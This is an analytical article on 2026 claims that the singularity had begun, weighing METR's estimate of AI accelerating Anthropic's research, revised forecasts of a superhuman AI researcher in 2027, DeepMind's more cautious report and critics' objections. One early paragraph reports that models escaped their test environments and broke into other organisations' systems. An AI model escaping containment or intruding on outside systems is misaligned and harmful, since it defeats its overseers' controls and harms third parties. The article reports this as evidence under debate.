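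## AI doing research and the claim that the singularity has begun, 2026

Every forecast of an intelligence explosion depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, and until 2026 forecasters had to guess. That year AI companies and outside evaluators began publishing estimates. Several of the technology industry's best-known people also announced that the singularity had already started, most of them before the estimates came out.

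### The declarations

Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, collected the statements for *Fortune* magazine.

| Speaker | When | Claim | Meaning of "singularity" | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | January | "We have entered the singularity" | Not defined | Runs SpaceX, which develops the Grok models |
| Sam Altman | July | Agreed with Musk | Not defined | Chief executive of OpenAI |
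| Patrick and John Collison | August | It began on 1 January | A "fuzzy" term, used as a working assumption | Founders of Stripe, which handles payments for online businesses |
| Jack Clark | 17 October | It began this year | AI speeds up science until people struggle to keep up | Co-founder of Anthropic |
| Demis Hassabis | By November | Humanity is "in the foothills" of it | Its early stages | Chairman of Google DeepMind |

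According to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Musk's evidence was that AI systems had hacked outside computers and solved open mathematical problems. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, replied that the companies had simply failed to isolate the models properly, and that engineers elsewhere do such isolation routinely. The mathematics is much better evidence for a singularity than the hacking, which is weak evidence because an escape depends on how well the environment was built as well as on how capable the model is.

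The Collisons told Stripe's investors that they had been operating since January on the assumption that the world was in the singularity. Stripe told Kahn that the number of companies using its service to incorporate had more than doubled, and that sign-ups had risen 50 per cent in a year. The median new customer was earning 50 per cent more than the previous year's had at the same stage. An analysis of US census data found 20 per cent more one-person firms since 2025 but little change in the formation of larger ones, which suggests that AI agents are doing work that founders used to hire people for. These are large changes for Stripe, but they fall far short of the 20 per cent annual growth in economic output that William Nordhaus looked for.

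All six speakers stand to gain if investors and customers believe them. Alphabet, Google's parent, expected to spend about $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and other projects, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Clark acknowledged being both a narrator of AI's progress and one of the people causing it. These commercial interests are a good reason to rely on evidence that outsiders can check, though they don't settle whether the claim is true.

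### Clark's argument from scientific discovery

Clark made the fullest case in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. The text, published in his newsletter as *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), describes the singularity as AI making science and technology move so fast that people find it hard to keep up. He quotes Vernor Vinge's prediction that progress will be much more rapid once greater-than-human intelligence drives it. For Vinge, however, the singularity was the arrival of that intelligence. Clark's description requires only the acceleration, so he can say the singularity began in 2026 without showing that any machine is more intelligent than people in general.

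Clark starts from Bloom and colleagues' finding that research productivity has fallen for half a century while the number of researchers has grown. AI can now do some of the researchers' work. In software, he says, AI systems are already more capable and efficient than the vast majority of engineers, and Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years.

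Clark expects the same to happen in the rest of science. In biology, researchers have used AI to design viruses from scratch and to identify candidate drugs, and some drugs designed largely by AI are in trials. AI systems are also increasingly able to operate laboratory equipment remotely, which could speed up work on batteries and fuel cells. He argues that these examples matter more together than separately because they come from the same technology, and mostly from the same kind of general model. An improvement to that kind of model could help many sciences at once. He concludes that innovation may speed up across the economy and that inventions like the internet, which create whole industries, may come more often.

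Clark's best evidence is the year's mathematical results. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It also settled the Jacobian conjecture, about when a system of polynomials can be reversed, and several questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Clark says AI supplied the central insight in many cases. In October OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model on more than 370 open problems.

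In mathematics, Clark's definition is close to literally true. Kahn reports that mathematicians expect to need months, perhaps years, to understand OpenAI's proofs.

It is harder to say how much the rate of discovery has changed. The 370 problems had accumulated over decades, and a single publication date doesn't show how long the model took to solve them. A new method may quickly solve the problems within its reach and then slow down. Several more years of results would show whether mathematics has permanently sped up.

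Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof, and companies can train a model on problems whose answers they can check. A drug still needs years of trials, however quickly somebody designs it. Max More argued in 1998 that even a superintelligence would have to wait for experiments. Clark's evidence is strong for mathematics and software, but his claim about science as a whole is still a forecast.

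### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, which measures time horizons, tried to find out how fast AI research was moving. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published its conclusions on 5 November. Anthropic provided training and computing data, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff.

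Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised by a speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

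The figure depends partly on models that the public can't use. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with a smaller model called Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR got a higher figure by including the newer models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%". Staff said that AI mostly helped human researchers and seldom made important contributions alone. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind several times about possible obstacles and wasn't confident in that conclusion.

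Staff gave much higher estimates of their own gains. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since people had answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey because of its sample size and wording. METR's 2025 trial is another reason for caution, since programmers in it thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

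If the staff figures are even roughly right, however, overall progress sped up much less than individual work did. Anthropic's researchers wrote almost ten times as much code and reported being twelve times as productive, while the company's models improved only twice as fast. Researchers still have to decide what to try, wait for experiments and share a limited supply of computers, so a large gain in one part of the work produces a much smaller gain overall.

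Infobae also lists METR's doubts about the index. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much more useful the models have become. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look fast by comparison. But the estimate could soon be too low if AI takes over more of the research.

Another possible explanation is better training methods. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to models trained to reason step by step. Such models can't easily explain all of METR's result, because Anthropic released its first one in February 2025, well before the slower period ended.

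Outsiders can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it under its right to remove confidential information. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that it made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

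KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free use of their models. This independence makes its report more credible than a company's own announcement. The public still can't see the evidence and has to trust METR's reading of it, which matters most for the 80 per cent figure, since METR itself called that a guess.

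### From a doubling to a 1.7-fold speed-up

A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 more than the old pace. If AI caused 80 per cent of that extra speed, then

AI-driven speed-up = 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

With AI's help alone, a year of research would produce a little over twenty months of progress at the old rate. If the contributions to the speedup are multiplied rather than added, the answer is nearly the same, since 1.9 to the power 0.8 is 1.67.

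The uncertainty in the two inputs matters much more than the method.

| Overall pace compared with before | If AI caused 80% of the increase | If AI caused half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 3.0 | 2.60 | 2.00 |

The calculation also combines figures for different periods. The 1.9 is an average for the whole year from October 2025, while the 80 per cent refers to the acceleration at the end of that year, and METR thought AI's contribution had been growing.

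*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that a 1.7-fold speed-up in progress requires a larger rise in research effort. If progress rises with the square root of research effort, because people duplicate one another's work and compete for computers, then AI must have multiplied effective effort by 1.7 × 1.7, or about 2.9.

### A superhuman AI researcher in 2027

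METR's result surprised Lifland and colleagues, the forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who of the group expected the fastest progress, gave a 50 per cent chance that a superhuman AI researcher, able to replace a company's human researchers, would exist before 2029. Even his version of their model gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November.

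METR's report was the biggest reason for their new forecast of 10 November. They calculated that the speed-up was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed AI down. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

They used several methods.

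| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's "research taste" in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising speed-up from each extra point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
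| Use a simple model of self-improving software by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Research taste means skill in judging which experiments are worth doing. The first method assumes that the recent pace continues without further acceleration. The last method allows AI to keep speeding up its own development and starts from a higher estimate of taste. In the typical run that passes the filter, AI already had the taste of a median human researcher in September 2026.

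That is a strong assumption, because designing a useful test of AI takes this kind of taste, and METR's staff had judged none of the AI-designed tests useful. Discarding every run that didn't match METR's figure can also mislead, because it left Lifland and his colleagues with a small and unusual group. If the original model left out something important, the remaining runs may match the present for the wrong reasons and predict the future poorly. Lifland's team looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

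They also tried keeping only the runs with a speed-up of 1.2-fold in May and 1.7-fold in November, and this moved the date later. AI's extra contribution would have risen from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months. But at the low end of METR's range, the November speed-up would be 1.24-fold, almost the same as in May, leaving hardly any acceleration to extrapolate. The forecast for 2027 therefore depends heavily on a number that METR gave with wide uncertainty.

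The agreement between methods is less reassuring than it looks, because several use Anthropic's data, so an error in it would affect several dates at once, and four only extend a recent trend. Still, most of these are discovery-rate estimates based on recorded measurements, which the original *AI 2027* forecast didn't have. If METR's central estimate is right, the first method gives a date of 2027 even without further acceleration.

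### Google DeepMind's different answer

Three weeks earlier, Google DeepMind had reached a more cautious conclusion in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for Google's new flagship model. DeepMind questioned twelve senior managers and specialists and found no significant speed-up of AI research from start to finish, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026).

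AI wrote more than 75 per cent of DeepMind's working code, but people still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and diagnosed problems in training. Researchers handed 11.9 per cent of code changes over completely to an agent in September, up from 7.5 per cent in April.

A straight line through those two figures rises 0.88 percentage points a month and reaches 100 per cent in early 2035. If the share instead kept doubling every seven and a half months, it would reach 100 per cent in August 2028. Growth in a share normally slows as it approaches 100 per cent, so the second date is probably too early, but two measurements aren't enough to tell which curve is more accurate.

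DeepMind also has a capability index, built from 92 tests. It rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power.

DeepMind's report is weaker evidence against an acceleration in AI progress than it first appears, although news reports presented it as a denial that progress was speeding up. The figure of 0.118 is 30 per cent more than 0.091, and 30 per cent is the lowest figure that METR thought plausible for Anthropic. The difference isn't statistically significant, but that could mean either that nothing has changed or that six months is too short to tell. Anthropic may also use AI more effectively in its research than DeepMind does. The report does suggest that even if Anthropic's progress has doubled, the whole industry's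 may not have.

Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said in October that the company was starting to get onto the "treadmill" of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to develop better AI. But later that month Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, said in an interview for Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* that "we are pretty far from the end state". Brin was talking about researchers and models working together, and Pichai about a loop that runs without people, so both can be right. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* mentions a Gladstone AI report in which most of the researchers interviewed, including some from Anthropic and DeepMind, expected recursive self-improvement within three to twelve months. That forecast is hard to judge without knowing which kind they meant.

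At the end of November, DeepMind's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement had contributed to the company's recent gains. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* and other reports put this in their headlines. But he gave no measure of the improvement, as unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) points out, and he insisted that people would keep supervising the process. He also credited investments made six or seven months earlier and denied any sudden change, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*.

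Xataka gives an example of AI self-improvement at Google. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, an agent built on Gemini, made one important component of Gemini's software 23 per cent faster. According to DeepMind, this cut Gemini's total training time by only 1 per cent. Other work took up nearly all of the training time.

### Definitions, old tools and steep curves

Gary Marcus, the psychologist who said in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, calls the idea that AI has passed the singularity "laughable". According to Live Science, he uses the term in I. J. Good's sense, a machine that can do anything an expert can and much more. He and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten tasks that AI would have to do at least as well as the best people to count as human-level, including writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries.

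By that standard Musk and Altman are wrong, because AI still does badly at many physical tasks and falls short of the best experts in some fields. Clark can reply that he is describing an acceleration, which could begin before any machine meets the standard. Good's feedback loop requires only a machine skilled at designing machines, not one that can also write screenplays. Marcus's objection therefore counts against the claim that the singularity has arrived, but not against the 2027 forecast.

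Crowcroft accepted that AI was slowly becoming the main way to improve AI. He said that OpenAI and Mark Handley, a professor at University College London, had recently used AI agents to rewrite the communications software in OpenAI's data centres. But he added that people have used tools to make better tools since they worked flint, and that programmers have long relied on compilers, which translate their code for the machine.

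Robin Hanson made a similar point in 1998, when he argued to Vinge that better computers had helped engineers for decades without speeding up Moore's law. That history is a good reason to doubt that AI assistance alone leads to a runaway. AI would differ from a compiler if it could take over choosing what to build and how to test it. People still make most of those choices at Anthropic and DeepMind, so Crowcroft's comparison fits the AI of 2026 fairly well. It would stop fitting if a superhuman AI researcher arrived, because compilers have never replaced the people who write them.

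The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that the future looks impossibly steep and the past looks flat from any point on an exponential curve, so feeling that we are at a turning point is no evidence that we are. He thinks people will recognise a singularity only in hindsight. Kevin Kelly made much the same objection to Ray Kurzweil's charts. The objection is a good answer to anyone who relies on how fast things seem to be moving.

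This problem largely does not affect METR's measurement. Ramez Naam explains in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the index's designers intended a steady rise in points to represent exponential growth in ability. Steady exponential growth would then add the same number of points every month, anywhere on the curve. If the index works as intended, a doubling of the monthly gain is a real change in the growth rate.

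### Agents on real work

Naam's records of work inside OpenAI and Google challenge the 2027 forecast more directly. Agents there succeeded 80 per cent of the time only on tasks that take a person several minutes, while extrapolations from benchmarks implied several hours. The gap is partly because an expert who knows a project may work up to ten times as fast as the newcomers METR timed. Even after a tenfold correction, the benchmark figures are three or four times too high.

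These records don't contradict METR's doubling. Suppose an agent completes four out of five 15-minute tasks, and its user needs three minutes to check each result and redoes the failures. The average task then takes the user

3 + (0.2 × 15) = 6 minutes

which is two and a half times as fast as doing everything by hand. Unreliable agents can therefore speed up research considerably while people supervise them. But a company run only by AI researchers would have nobody to catch the failures, and small errors add up over a long project. The short tasks are better evidence against a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 than against a speed-up in 2026.

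*The Real World vs the Graphs* also questions where Anthropic's acceleration came from. Anthropic had been behind its competitors, and part of its rapid progress was catching up, which is easier than advancing the frontier. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration. This can be true even if training compute didn't grow faster, because companies also spend money on staff, data and experiments. Naam called it irresponsible of Anthropic to withhold evidence that could help settle the matter.

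According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Imas and Garicano also concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, because in both fields researchers can check results, and persistence and wide knowledge turn up many improvements that people have missed. He notes that AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but has since solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He estimates that an automated researcher that thinks ten times as fast as a person and never stops would do about fifty times as much work in a week.

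The comparison with mathematics is only partly convincing. Checking a proof takes little computing power, but testing a new training method on a large model may take weeks and thousands of expensive chips. An AI that thinks fifty times as fast can't make that experiment finish fifty times sooner. It might choose better experiments or learn more from small ones, and Patel's argument depends on how far these improvements can reduce the need for large experiments.

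### Quiggin's postponed singularity

The economist John Quiggin published *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin 2026) on 19 October, the same day as Clark's newsletter. Its subtitle compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which people joke is always twenty years away. Charles Platt had made a similar complaint about AI forecasts to Vinge more than thirty years earlier. The post is mostly a reprint of Quiggin's 2005 review of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. Its argument is about demand, and it does not calculate when superhuman AI will arrive.

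In *Singularity draft review*, John Q (2005) asked what happens to spending on computing as its price falls. The answer depends on the elasticity of demand. If it is 1.5, halving the price makes people buy 2.8 times as much, and total spending rises by 41 per cent. If it is 0.5, they buy only 1.4 times as much, and spending falls by 29 per cent.

As in Nordhaus's model, computing's contribution to growth fades if the elasticity is below 1, while growth speeds up towards the pace of Moore's law if it is above 1. Quiggin's example was communications, where he put productivity growth at 4 or 5 per cent a year for decades and about 70 per cent after digital technology took over around 1990. Steady growth requires an elasticity very close to 1, which he called a "knife-edge". In 2005 he thought the figure was slightly above 1, so he was unconvinced by the singularity but didn't rule out extraordinary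 growth.

By late November, Quiggin still regarded the question as open. *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026) describes one future in which superintelligent agents take over the economy, and another in which AI transforms coding and mathematics but leaves most other fields largely unchanged. He found the second a bit more plausible because spending on AI seemed to be levelling off, but said nobody could tell for sure.

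Quiggin's argument concerns the economy, so it isn't a direct answer to the claim that AI is speeding up AI research. A company could build a superhuman AI researcher while most other businesses carried on as before. But such research needs enormous computing power, which investors finance because they expect customers to pay for AI. If demand falls short of their expectations, as Quiggin thinks somewhat likely, the data-centre boom will end, and both human and AI researchers will have fewer computers to test their ideas on.
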